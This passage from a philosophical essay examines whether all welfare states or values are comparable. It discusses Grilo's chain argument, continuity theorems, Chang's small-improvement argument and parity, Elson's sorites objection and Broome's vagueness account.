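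It is harder to explain why comparability should end at an exact point, such as a rate of ½ between friendship and pleasure. But "rich" raises the same puzzle, and few people conclude that everyone is rich. Chang's argument for parity relies on a premise that is related to the preservation premise but more restricted, and critics object that this premise works like the repeated premise of a sorites.

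Schmeidler was more cautious about his conditions than many who use them. Khan and Uyanık quote his remark that topological conditions have no intuitive meaning in the behavioural sciences but may imply "a very restrictive condition". They also quote the decision theorist Peter Wakker, who regards such assumptions as harmless alone but advises judging them in combination with the other assumptions. On a connected space, Schmeidler's conditions together imply completeness and therefore the preservation premise. Someone who believes in incomparable states has as much reason to reject one of these conditions as to reject the preservation premise.

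### Versions for lotteries

Expected welfare compares gambles as well as certain outcomes, so versions of the theorem for gambles are closer to the question about world states. A lottery here is a list of prizes with a probability for each. Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, considers lotteries over finitely many prizes and a non-trivial preorder that satisfies an axiom called independence. Independence requires that p is at least as good as q exactly when a mixture of p with some third lottery r is at least as good as the same mixture of q with r. Dubra then proves that any two of the following conditions imply the third:

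- **Herstein–Milnor:** for all lotteries p, q and r, the values of α for which αp + (1 − α)q is at least as good as r form a closed set.
- **Archimedean:** if p is better than q, then for any lottery r, αp + (1 − α)r is better than q for some α strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Completeness:** every two lotteries are ranked.

Dubra's proof shows that, given independence, the first two conditions produce the closed and open sets that Schmeidler's theorem requires. Under this Archimedean condition, if p is better than q, one can mix in some small chance of anything else without changing the ranking. This resembles the preservation premise, with the small chance in place of the tiny change.

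The two-goods ranking violates it. Suppose we rank lotteries by their expected amounts of pleasure and friendship, so that one is at least as good as another when it has at least as much of both. Then (10, 11) for certain is better than (10, 10) for certain. But if there is a one-in-a-billion chance of getting (0, 0) instead of (10, 11), expected pleasure falls to 9.99999999 while expected friendship stays above 10, so the gamble is incomparable with (10, 10). Any other chance of (0, 0) that keeps expected friendship above 10 has the same effect. Comparisons between actions can be just as sensitive when an action has a set of expected values, one for each acceptable probability function.

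In *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, McCarthy and Mikkola (2017) drop the restriction to finitely many prizes and distinguish two Archimedean conditions. The stronger one is Dubra's. The weaker one applies only when the lottery mixed in is worse than q, so it doesn't cover lotteries incomparable with q. Together with independence and a condition equivalent to Herstein–Milnor, the weaker condition makes comparability transitive, which Grilo leaves unstated, but it doesn't guarantee completeness.

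When comparability is transitive, the options divide into groups. All options within a group are ranked against each other, and none is ranked against anything in another group. In McCarthy and Mikkola's example, the options are pairs of numbers, and one pair is at least as good as another only if their second numbers are equal and its first number is at least as large. They point out that this structure is demanding, because it means that nothing is better than both of two incomparable options, or worse than both. Yet people who can't compare two realistic options can easily imagine something better than both, and something worse. If Patricia's two careers are both better than a life of agony, transitivity makes the careers comparable with each other. Likewise, if one world state is worse than all the others, transitivity makes every pair of states comparable.

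McCarthy and Mikkola call their theorem an impossibility result. They regard the stronger Archimedean condition and the closed condition as comparably plausible in the abstract, and find it remarkable that accepting both means accepting the much-criticised completeness axiom. Among the responses they consider are rejecting one of the continuity conditions in a particular application, treating the theorem as a new argument for completeness, and treating it as an argument against independence. Rejecting independence looks unpromising, because Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, derive completeness from the usual forms of the two continuity conditions without assuming it. That leaves a choice between the continuity conditions and incomparability, and the theorem doesn't settle which to give up. The intuitive support for the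 continuity conditions comes largely from complete rankings, where accepting one condition means accepting the other.

### Ratios along the chain

In Grilo's stronger sense of "comparable", two pains must stand in a definite finite ratio, and ratios do carry along a chain. If s₁ has r₁ times the welfare of s₀, s₂ has r₂ times the welfare of s₁, and so on, then

welfare of sₙ = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ × welfare of s₀

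A product of finitely many finite numbers is finite, so Grilo's argument is valid in this sense, apart from the problem with states of zero welfare. The hill is not a counterexample, because points on the hill have a ranking but no ratios of welfare.

But the neighbour premise is now much harder to accept. The fact that two pains feel practically the same is a reason to think that neither is much worse than the other, but not that one is exactly 1.0000001 times as bad as the other rather than *roughly* as bad, with no exact figure. Anyone who thinks, as Parfit came to, that value itself is imprecise will deny that neighbours always have an exact ratio.

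Small amounts of imprecision can add up along the chain. Suppose each pain is between 0.999 and 1.001 times as bad as the one before, and there is no more exact fact about how bad it is. After 10,000 steps, the last pain could be anywhere from about 1/22,000 to about 22,000 times as bad as the first, so the chain wouldn't settle which is worse. Over the 5 × 10¹⁰¹ steps of Grilo's hot-water chain, an imprecision of one part in 10¹⁰¹ at each step, far too small for anyone to feel, could leave the final ratio uncertain by a factor of about 150 in either direction.

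The argument is most persuasive to someone who moves between the two senses of "comparable" without noticing. Neighbouring pains can plausibly be ranked, but ranking each neighbouring pair in a chain doesn't guarantee that the first and last can be ranked. Exact ratios between neighbours would guarantee it, but the electron example gives little reason to believe that such ratios exist.

### Superiority between neighbours

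The chain is a bigger problem for opponents of Grilo who accept a complete ranking but deny that torture and pinpricks have a finite exchange rate. In *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) consider a sequence of goods in which each is only marginally worse than the one before. Suppose the first is weakly superior to the last, meaning that some amount of the first is better than any amount of the last. If the ranking is complete and transitive, at least one good must be weakly superior to the next one in the sequence.

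We can prove this by supposing that none is. Then for any amount of the first good, some amount of the second is at least as good. Some amount of the third is at least as good as that amount of the second, and so on down the sequence. By transitivity, some amount of the last good is at least as good as the amount of the first we started with. This holds for every starting amount, so the first good isn't weakly superior to the last after all.

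Unlike weak superiority, strong superiority can hold between the first and last goods in a sequence without holding between any neighbours. *On Millian Discontinuities* uses a sequence of three goods worth 5, 3 and 2. Suppose each further unit of the same good adds half as much as the previous one. Any amount of the third good is then worth less than 4, so the first good is strongly superior to it, since one unit of the first is better than any amount of the third. But the first is not strongly superior to the second, because three units of the second are worth 5.25, and the second is not strongly superior to the third, because three units of the third are worth 3.5. Weak superiority still holds between neighbours, as the proof requires, since two units of the first good are worth 7.5 and any amount of the second is worth less than 6.

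The example depends on extra units counting for less and less. If every unit counts equally, weak and strong superiority coincide. Suppose five units of a lesser good are at least as good as one unit of a greater one. Then 500 units of the lesser good are at least as good as 100 of the greater, and the same reasoning applies to any amount of the greater good, so it isn't even weakly superior.

For pains, this gives Grilo's opponents two options. Someone who thinks that every second of pain counts equally, that every pair of pains is ranked, and that torture is worse than any length of mild discomfort must accept that, at some temperature, making the water 10⁻¹⁰⁰ °C hotter would make a single second in it worse than any length of time in the cooler water. Someone who thinks that further seconds count for less can avoid this. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt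 breaks* defends a position of this sort against the common claim that such views must contain a single abrupt step. Anyone who holds this position must still accept that, at some temperature, *enough* time in the slightly hotter water is worse than any length of time in the cooler water, which is easier to believe but still strange.

One can also avoid the break by rejecting an assumption about adjacent outcomes. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) discusses a similar sequence from the philosopher Larry Temkin, which runs from a very satisfactory outcome to a disastrous one, with each outcome only slightly worse than the one before. Temkin assumes that the standard continuity axiom of decision theory holds for adjacent outcomes. The paper concludes that, contrary to appearances, this assumption is probably the source of the problem.

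In the case of superiority, completeness could be the assumption to reject. The proof assumes that if an amount of the first good is not better than an amount of the second, then that amount of the second is at least as good. This follows only if the two amounts are comparable. If some amounts are not, a sequence can lead from a superior good to an inferior one without any good being even weakly superior to the next. At some point in the sequence, a certain amount of one good would be incomparable with large amounts of the next. So someone who is sure that torture is worse than any number of pinpricks, and equally sure that no tiny change in temperature could matter so much, has a reason to think that some pains are incomparable.

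## Incomparability and Chang's fourth relation

There is also a direct argument that in some pairs of items, neither item is better and the two aren't exactly equally good. It rests on what happens when one of the two gets slightly better, so doubts about complete rankings don't depend on cases involving torture or long chains of pains.

### The small-improvement argument

Decision theorists had the idea first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Joseph Raz later applied it to value, using the example of someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to the strength of moral requirements.

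Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher, and fills in the details so that neither seems the better career. Now raise the lawyer's salary by $1,000. The legal career is better than it was, but it doesn't seem to follow that it is better than the career in philosophy. In general form:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
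3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either.

The argument is valid as long as "at least as good as" is transitive. If A and B were equally good, then A+, which is better than A, would also be better than B.

The improvement has to be small. An extra million dollars a year might make the legal career better than the philosophical one whether or not the original careers were equally good. Raz therefore treats passing the test as enough to show that two options are not equal, but he doesn't claim that every unequal pair will pass it.

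One might object that $1,000 makes the first career better only as a *legal* career, so the standard of comparison changes partway through the argument. Chang answers by comparing two legal careers, one in corporate law and one in public interest law. An extra $1,000 for the public interest lawyer still doesn't seem to settle which is better.

The test works for world states too. Suppose two histories of the world differ only in whether Patricia becomes an artist or a banker, and neither seems better. If adding one more pleasant afternoon to her life as an artist doesn't make that history better than the other, the two were not equally good. Someone who thinks each history has an exact amount of welfare must reply that one of them was already better, or that they were equal and the extra afternoon does make the artist history better.

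### Ignorance and the coffee drinker

Since the argument is valid, critics attack the judgements it relies on. Donald Regan and others object that we may just not know which option is better. The same pattern of judgements arises with things that certainly can be ranked. For example, a traveller who lifts two heavy suitcases may be unable to tell which is heavier. If she adds a pair of socks to one, she still can't tell, although that suitcase is now heavier than before. This doesn't show that the suitcases lack exact weights.

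Chang replies with a case in which there seems to be nothing left to find out. You taste a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant jasmine tea, and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to you than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. You are the authority on how things taste to you, so a critic who insists on a hidden ranking has to say that you can't know which of two drinks you find tastier. Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that a drinker might not know, because the memory of the coffee fades while she drinks the tea, a problem he had had with whiskies. Chang answers that we could instead compare two dresses hanging side by side.

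Andersson (2017), in *How It All Relates*, doubts that anyone has this authority. In a long row of drinks, each might taste exactly like the next to you, although the first and last taste quite different. If drinks you can't tell apart always taste equally good to you, then each drink tastes as good as the next, but the first and last may not taste equally good. "Tastes as good to me" would then not be transitive, and the small-improvement argument needs transitivity. If instead imperceptible differences can affect how good a drink tastes, then people can be wrong about which tastes better to them. Chang accepts that they can be wrong about such tiny differences, but the contrast between coffee and tea is large and obvious.

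That doesn't quite answer the objection. The three ordinary relations could still cover the case if the coffee is slightly tastier than both teas, by a margin the drinker fails to notice. She could then notice a small difference between two teas but not a similar difference between tea and coffee. This is plausible, because it is easier to see which of two greys is lighter than whether a grey is lighter than a red.

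Even if Chang is right about the drinks, a critic could accept the result only for matters of taste, since no one has first-person authority over which career is better or over the total welfare of a world. For such cases Chang imagines an appointments committee comparing the philosophical talent that two candidates, Aye and Bea, have shown in their work so far. The members read everything, consult experts, argue at length and conclude that neither candidate is more talented. Chang thinks they have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for ranking one above the other. Those who believe in a hidden ranking must explain why careful people so often make the same mistake. They can answer that a committee that can't detect a small difference will naturally report that there isn't one.

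Chang's final reply does not rely on judgements about particular cases. Take two very different careers, X and Y. Suppose that X would be worse than Y at a low enough salary and better at a high enough one, but that adding a single dollar can never take X from worse than Y to better. If we raise X's salary a dollar at a time, we must reach some version, X\*, that is neither worse nor better than Y. If X\* and Y were equally good, X\* with 50 cents more would be better than Y and X\* with 50 cents less would be worse. These two versions differ by one dollar, which contradicts the supposition. So X\* is neither better than Y, nor worse, nor equally good.

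The reasoning is valid, but anyone who believes that careers have exact values will reject the assumption about the dollar. They think there is a salary at which X and Y are exactly equal, so a one-dollar raise from just below that salary to just above it changes X from worse than Y to better. It seems strange that one dollar can make this difference, but it also seems strange that one pound can make someone rich.

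The drinks example is a bigger problem for hedonists than the careers example. Careers offer many kinds of good, and a hedonist can reply that only the pleasure in them counts. But the enjoyment of a drink is itself a pleasure. If neither of two such enjoyments is better than the other, and they aren't equally good, then even one person's pleasures within a few minutes can't all be placed on a single scale.

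### Why Raz calls such items incomparable

In their edited collection *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz (2022) trace much of the modern debate to Raz's use of the test in 1986. For Raz, the mark of incomparability is that one option can improve without becoming better than the other. His conclusion follows from his definition, since he calls two options incomparable when neither is better and they are not of equal value.

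Andersson reports that Raz thought the most important source of incomparability was that our values are incompletely defined. Pay and interesting work both contribute to how good a career is, but the idea of a good career may not determine how much pay makes up for a given amount of boredom. The same could be true of welfare if it has several ingredients. Perhaps the idea of a life going well does not determine how much pleasure makes up for a lost friendship. If so, learning more about the two lives being compared would not tell us how much pleasure is enough.

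Another of Raz's explanations is about relationships. A man who would consider selling time with his wife for the right price has misunderstood what marriage is, and Raz thinks that refusing such exchanges is part of what makes some relationships possible. The husband's refusal shows what he owes his wife, but this is less relevant to world states because someone who ranks two histories from an impartial standpoint isn't offering to sell anything.

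### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but not Raz's conclusion. She thinks Raz has assumed that better, worse and equally good are the only ways two things can compare, an assumption she calls the Trichotomy Thesis. To show that this is a real question and not a matter of definition, she imagines people who recognise only "better" and "worse" and therefore call two equally good things incomparable. These people have overlooked a relation, and those who recognise only three may have done the same. Chang had already warned, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays, against defining incomparability in terms of these three relations.

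Her chaining argument is meant to show that some items which pass the small-improvement test are comparable after all. It uses the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, and a very bad sculptor whom she names Talentlessi. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets it out in numbered steps, roughly as follows:

1. Mozart is neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor exactly as creative.
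2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is far more creative.
3. A series of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next only by a small amount in one respect of creativity.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next.
5. Therefore Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.
6. Since none of the three ordinary relations holds between them, some fourth relation does.

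Chang calls this fourth relation parity, and says that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par.

The fourth step is the preservation premise, with Mozart as the fixed third item. Chang's principle is that, between two very different items, a small difference in one respect "cannot trigger incomparability where before there was comparability". She doesn't assume that comparability is transitive. If it were, she wouldn't need the series, because Mozart and Michelangelo are each comparable with Talentlessi.

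Chang's version is narrower than the one that implies universal comparability. It covers only items that are very different, so she can't start the series from Mozart and needs someone like Talentlessi. This is rarely a problem, since she thinks a very poor example of one kind of thing can almost always be compared with an excellent example of another.

She also limits the principle to cases where we can balance one respect against another. Her exception is the view, common among economists from the 1930s onwards, that we can't weigh one person's well-being against another's. On this view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Outcomes are then ranked in the same way as the earlier states with pleasure and friendship, so a small change in one person's well-being can make two incomparable outcomes comparable.

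This exception is important for world states because they contain the welfare of many different creatures. Someone who thinks that no amount of a chicken's welfare can be weighed against a person's can accept Chang's argument and still hold that many pairs of world states are incomparable.

Many small changes can also introduce a new kind of value. If a lawyer's salary rises in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, which was the average income of the richest 1% of American households, the lawyer joins the upper class at some point. If being upper class itself affects how good the career is, later careers in the series differ from earlier ones in more than pay. Chang replies that she needs only one series in which no new kind of value appears, and she thinks the series of sculptors is one.

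### What parity would mean

Chang supports her principle with the idea of an evaluative difference, meaning a difference in how good two things are. If one career is better than another, they have an evaluative difference. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are incomparable, there is no difference, not even a zero one. She finds it hard to see how a slight change in one respect could turn a definite difference into none.

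According to Andersson and Herlitz, Chang has suggested that the difference between items on a par has a size but no direction, so it isn't zero but favours neither item. The idea is unfamiliar because a difference between two numbers always has a direction unless it is zero. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity without using directionless differences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account says that one item is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and that two items are on a par if we are rationally permitted to prefer either one. If two careers are on a par, two sensible people who know all the facts could therefore prefer different ones without either making a mistake.

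If Chang's argument works, it supports much less than Grilo wants. Patricia's life as a banker is better than a life of unrelieved agony. Suppose we improve the life of agony one respect at a time until it becomes her life as an artist. By Chang's principle, every life in the series is comparable with her life as a banker, including the last. But the small-improvement argument implies that the artist's life is neither better nor worse than the banker's, nor equally good, so the two lives are on a par. They have no exact ratio, and we can't give each a single number that reflects how they compare. To get from the preservation premise to a complete ranking, Grilo would also have to refute the small-improvement argument.

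Chang thinks it makes a practical difference whether we call two options on a par or incomparable, because a choice can be justified only if the options can be compared. Boot (2008) disagrees in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*. In both cases, neither option is better than the other, so reason permits either choice and requires neither. The options also aren't equally good, so the choice between them isn't a matter of indifference. Raz already held that reason can rule out bad options and leave the will to decide among the rest, and Boot argues that parity leaves the chooser in the same position.

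### Does the principle assume what it should prove?

Boot also argues that Chang's principle is false, because small changes in one respect can cause larger changes in how two things compare. In his example, career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, and career B scores 5 and 10. A poor career C, which scores 1 and 5, is worse than B in both respects. Raising C's salary step by step eventually turns it into A. Once the salary passes 5, the improved career is better than B in one respect and worse in the other. Ranking the two requires weighing salary against environment only after that point, and Chang and Raz disagree about whether anyone can do this.

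Chang could start the series later, with a career that pays slightly more than B but has a much worse environment, and is still clearly the worse career. Boot answers that we can ignore extra pay of a few cents, and only need to weigh it once it becomes significant. He says we commit the "insignificant amount fallacy" if we infer that we can compare large amounts of two goods because we can compare a large amount of one with a trivial amount of the other.

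But ignoring a few cents looks like a way of weighing them. If the two careers had the same working environment, a few extra cents would make one very slightly better. The cents therefore have some value, and they fail to change the verdict only because the better environment is worth more. Someone who accepts this has already compared salary with environment, at least roughly.

Finally, Boot grants Chang that a career C could pay significantly more than B and still be clearly worse. It would then be irrational to choose C over B, whereas it is rational to choose either A or B. So somewhere along the series the choice stops having a single right answer. Raz and others treat this as a sign that two options have become incomparable, and Boot says that Chang can't simply assume Raz and the others are wrong. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the principle is false. If two options were on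 a par, it would also be rational to choose either, so Chang would expect the same change.

In *Parity and Comparability* (2016), Andersson objects that the principle may beg the question and that it leaves very little room for incomparability. He reasons that any difference between two items can be broken down into small differences in single respects. If no such small difference can make comparable items incomparable, then no difference can, however large. Someone who believes in incomparability would therefore have no reason to accept the principle. Chang quotes the core of this reasoning in her reply, a chapter in the collection that Andersson and Herlitz edited.

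Chang replies that she never meant the principle to hold everywhere and has described the kinds of case in which it fails. Her restrictions leave some room for incomparability, but they make the principle harder to apply. It holds only where we can balance one respect against another, and Raz thinks that in hard cases there may be no fact about how they balance. To know that the principle covers Mozart and Michelangelo, we would have to know that their different creative strengths can be balanced, which is close to knowing that the two men are comparable. Chang says that balancing is especially difficult in hard cases, and that they must be examined one by one.

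The premises of any valid argument against a view rule that view out, so this alone doesn't make an argument beg the question. It matters whether there is independent reason to believe the premises. Chang's reason is that the principle is very hard to deny on reflection. Elson explains differently why people find it hard to deny.

### Whether "comparable with Mozart" is vague

Chang's chaining argument has the form of a sorites but, as she points out, that form alone doesn't make an argument fallacious. Hers would be fallacious if it relied on vagueness in the word "comparable".

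Chang suggests that "comparable" isn't vague, because vague words such as "bald" apply to a greater or lesser degree, while two things either are comparable or are not. She admits this argument may not be decisive. Her main defence is that pairs like Mozart and Michelangelo are not borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good".

To show this, she imagines Jack sorting things into two piles according to whether a word applies to them. He comes to Herbert, a borderline case of baldness. Jack already knows everything about Herbert's hair, so he may as well toss a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack don't really disagree. But if they have to decide whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo and again choose different piles, they do disagree, and each can give reasons. A coin toss wouldn't settle the matter, and Chang concludes that the difficulty of comparing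 the two artists doesn't come from vagueness.

Those who think that hard comparisons are merely vague reject this contrast. Elson grants it for the sake of argument, because his objection doesn't require Michelangelo to be a borderline case. Suppose Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart, and Talentlessi is definitely worse than Mozart. Between Talentlessi and Michelangelo there are mediocre sculptors, and it is unclear whether they are worse than Mozart or incomparable with him. "Comparable with Mozart" then has a vague boundary, like "rich". Chang's defence concerns Michelangelo, who is well inside the region of incomparability, but the vagueness is at its edge. Similarly, the sorites argument about rich people fails even though a billionaire is not a borderline case.

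This also explains why Chang's principle is so appealing. If "comparable with Mozart" has a vague boundary, we should expect the principle to seem true even if it is false, because people would find it as hard to believe that one small improvement could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart as that one extra pound could make someone rich.

In her 2022 chapter, Chang replies that Elson needs "comparable" to be vague although none of "better", "worse" and "equally good" is. That would be implausible, as she says, but Elson doesn't need it. In his account, the sculptors at the edge are on a vague border between being worse than Mozart and being incomparable with him, so "worse than Mozart" is vague too. He does deny that Michelangelo is on that border. Chang's reply doesn't answer this objection, and neither does her earlier point about degrees. Sculptors can be worse than Mozart to a greater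 or lesser degree, and if they stop being comparable with him where they stop being worse than him, comparability can have a vague boundary without coming in degrees itself.

Elson doesn't claim to have proved that the chaining argument is a sorites. We know that something has gone wrong in the argument about pounds because its conclusion, that a billionaire isn't rich, is plainly false. The chaining argument concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and nobody knows in the same way that this is false. But Elson does show that a believer in incomparability can explain why the principle is appealing without accepting it, so Chang needs some other reason for it.

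### A sharp edge or a vague one

Anyone who thinks that Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi but not with Michelangelo must accept that comparability gives out somewhere along the series. Boot's careers make it possible to say where. Suppose a unit of working environment is worth at least half a unit of salary and at most two units, and there is no more exact rate. Career B scores 5 for salary and 10 for environment. A career with a salary of x and an environment of 5 is 5 units short on environment, which is worth between 2.5 and 10 units of salary. The comparison then depends only on x:

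- If x is 7.5 or less, the career is worse than B.
- If x is between 7.5 and 15, neither career is at least as good as the other.
- If x is 15 or more, the career is at least as good as B.

Career A, with a salary of 10, is in the middle range, and it passes the small-improvement test, since raising its salary to 10.1 doesn't make it better than B. If careers in this range are incomparable with B, Chang's principle fails at a salary of 7.5, because a career with exactly that salary is comparable with B and one that pays a millionth of a unit more is not. Yet salary and environment can be balanced, at least roughly. For example, a career that scores 6 for salary and 5 for environment is worse than B although it pays more.

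A believer in incomparability can consistently accept this sharp edge, but it is odd that so small a difference in pay should matter so much. Chang's principle expresses this oddity. Elson says that the chaining argument adds nothing to the principle against such a person, because the principle already contradicts their view directly. This slightly understates the argument's value, since someone who had never thought about the edge might find, after being led through the series, that they can't believe in a sharp one.

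They can then say that the edge is vague. It is hard to believe that the lowest acceptable rate is exactly half a unit of salary. Perhaps it is unclear which rate between 0.4 and 0.6 is the lowest acceptable one. The edge then lies somewhere between salaries of 7 and 8, and careers with salaries in that range are borderline cases. Career A is well outside the range and remains definitely incomparable with B. On this view, we cannot truly say of any salary that comparability ends exactly there. Believers in incomparability must still reject Chang's principle as a general truth, but for the same reason that almost everyone rejects the premise that one more pound never makes anyone rich.

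Parity still leaves an edge. If careers in the middle range are on a par with B, a tiny rise in salary at 7.5 changes a career from worse than B to on a par with it, and the point where this happens is again either sharp or vague. Chang can say that exchanging one positive relation for another is less drastic than losing every such relation. After all, a tiny improvement can also turn "equally good" into "better". But if tiny changes can have that much effect, it is less obvious that they could never make two things incomparable.

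John Broome argues that if it is ever vague whether one thing is better than another, then none of the cases between clearly better and clearly worse are incomparable, so incomparability can't have a vague edge.

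## The view that every pair is ranked but the ranking can be vague

John Broome's *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997) opens by asking whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive. He thinks the question has no determinate answer because "more impressive than" is vague, not because the two are incomparable. He treats the pair as a borderline case, as a man with thinning hair may be a borderline case of "bald". He thinks "better than" is vague in the same way.

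### A row of churches

Broome imagines a row of churches, each more impressive than the last, and compares each with Stonehenge. In his example, which Piggins and Salles (2007) quote, the gospel chapel in Stoke Pewsey is less impressive than Stonehenge and St Peter's is more impressive. Between these two churches is what Broome calls a zone of indeterminacy, which includes Salisbury Cathedral. We could similarly compare Patricia's life as a banker with a series of better and better lives as an artist.

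Raz thinks it is false that a church in the zone is more impressive than Stonehenge, and also false that it is less impressive. Broome thinks both claims are neither true nor false.

Boot's two careers show how this could work. A scores 10 for salary and 5 for environment, while B scores 5 and 10. On Broome's view, we can treat each rate from half a unit of salary per unit of environment to two units as an acceptable way of making "better career" precise, which philosophers call a sharpening. At a rate of ½, A totals 12.5 and B totals 10, so A is better. At a rate of 2, A totals 20 and B totals 25, so B is better. At a rate of 1, they are equally good. On every sharpening, one of these three relations holds, so a supervaluationist counts it as true that A is better than B, worse than B or equally good, although none of the three is true by itself.

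An adjective can be vague even when its comparative is not. Constantinescu (2016), in *Vague Comparisons*, points out that "tall" is vague but "taller than" is exact, because height is measured by a single number. "Balder than" is vague because no rule combines the number of hairs, their thickness and their spread into one score. In the late 1920s, Gandhi had thin hair all over his scalp and Churchill had thicker hair with bare patches, and the question of which of them was balder may have no answer.

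If welfare has several ingredients, "better life" looks more like "balder than", which is vague, than "taller than", which is precise. A hedonist might hope that "contains more pleasure" is precise too, but a comparison involving only one ingredient can still be vague. Constantinescu thinks that "tastes sweeter than" can be vague even for two solutions of sugar in water, because we can measure the sugar exactly but not the taste. The same could be true of how much a burn hurts.

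### The collapsing principle

Someone who believes in incomparability can say that the churches in the middle of the row are incomparable with Stonehenge, and that only the edges of this zone are vague. Broome tries to rule this out with his collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y. His reason is that even the slightest advantage makes one thing better than another, and x seems to have an advantage if it can't count as worse but might count as better.

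Suppose, then, that the churches in the middle are incomparable with Stonehenge and that the zone's upper edge is vague:

1. For some church X at the edge, it is neither true nor false that X is more impressive than Stonehenge.
2. It is false that Stonehenge is more impressive than X. X is more impressive than the churches in the middle, so if Stonehenge were more impressive than X, it would be more impressive than those churches too.
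3. By the collapsing principle, it is true that X is more impressive than Stonehenge.

The third line contradicts the first, so the upper edge can't be vague, and similar reasoning applies to the lower edge. A zone of true incomparability would therefore need sharp edges, which is hard to believe for a phrase like "more impressive than". If the whole zone is vague, there is no contradiction. For any church in the zone, it is then not false that the church is more impressive than Stonehenge, and not false that Stonehenge is more impressive than the church, so the principle doesn't apply.

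Critics have mostly attacked the collapsing principle. Carlson (2004) calls it dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*. In his best-known counterexample, Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf has more rhetorical skill, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. It is false that Beth is better, and not false that Alf is. The collapsing principle then implies that Alf is better, and so that rhetorical skill does make someone a better philosopher, even though this was supposed to be indeterminate.

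Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, agree with Broome that there is no incomparability, but they reject his principle too. They imagine someone soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, when it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The same reasoning also implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then include some of the crown but not all of it, which is clearly wrong.

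Constantinescu defends the principle by restricting it to "genuine" comparative vagueness. The vagueness in "Alf is a better philosopher than Beth" is genuine if the comparison would still be vague after we drew a sharp line between good philosophers and the rest, and settled exactly what the two names refer to. The statue example fails this test because the vagueness is in what "the statue" refers to. Constantinescu thinks the Alf and Beth example fails too, because the comparison is no longer vague once we settle whether rhetorical skill helps to make someone a good philosopher.

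That last verdict is doubtful. In one of his own examples, Cee scores 97 on a numerical test and 52 on a verbal one, and Dee scores 75 on both. If we stipulate that anyone who scores at least 51 on each test is intelligent, then both are intelligent, but it is still vague which is *more* intelligent. We could likewise set a threshold for "good philosopher" that both Alf and Beth meet, without settling whether rhetorical skill would make one of them a better philosopher.

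Even without these counterexamples, a believer in incomparability would have little reason to accept the collapsing principle. If the lowest acceptable rate is vague between 0.4 and 0.6, as before, a career that scores 7.6 for salary and 5 for environment is clearly not better than B, but it is unclear whether B is better or the two are incomparable. This ranking is consistent, and its vagueness would pass Constantinescu's test, yet the principle rules it out. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) constructs a formal model of value relations that contains both vagueness and incommensurability. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues, without using the collapsing principle, that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of hard comparisons.

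### Tiny steps and vague rankings

If every acceptable sharpening of "better" ranks every pair of world states, then Grilo's conclusion, the neighbour premise and the preservation premise are all true in the weaker sense of "comparable". But the conclusion then doesn't depend on the tiny steps, because the assumption about sharpenings already implies that all states are comparable, however different they are. People who believe in incomparability will reject that assumption. They can say that a sharpening would fix the lowest and highest acceptable rates for trading one good against another and still leave some pairs unranked.

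Grilo also claims that any two pains have a definite ratio. Suppose that a year of torture is as bad as 10¹⁵ nematode-years of slight cold on one sharpening, as bad as 10²⁰ on another, and somewhere in between on the rest. Then 10²¹ nematode-years of cold are definitely worse than the torture and 10¹⁴ are definitely less bad, but it is indeterminate whether 10¹⁷ are worse. It is determinate that the two pains have an exact ratio, but not which ratio it is. If there is also an acceptable sharpening on which no amount of cold is as bad as the torture, then it isn't even determinate that they have a finite ratio.

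Vagueness also helps those of Grilo's opponents who rank every pair of pains, count every second equally and think torture is worse than any length of mild discomfort. These views commit them to an abrupt break at some water temperature. If different sharpenings put the break at different temperatures, it is no more troubling than the pound that makes someone rich. When Grilo asks where the break is, they can reply that there is one somewhere, but that it is not true of any particular temperature that the break is there.

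Chang's argument for parity also fails on this view. If one of the three ordinary relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo on every sharpening, the argument's first premise is false and there is no need for a fourth relation.

### A sharp ranking that nobody can know

Epistemicists think the word "better" already picks out a single exact ranking, so they don't need a range of sharpenings. But they think nobody can know all of this ranking. On their view, there may be an exact rate at which salary trades off against working environment, such as 1.13, that no inquiry could reveal. The traveller who can't tell which of her suitcases is heavier, by contrast, could weigh them.

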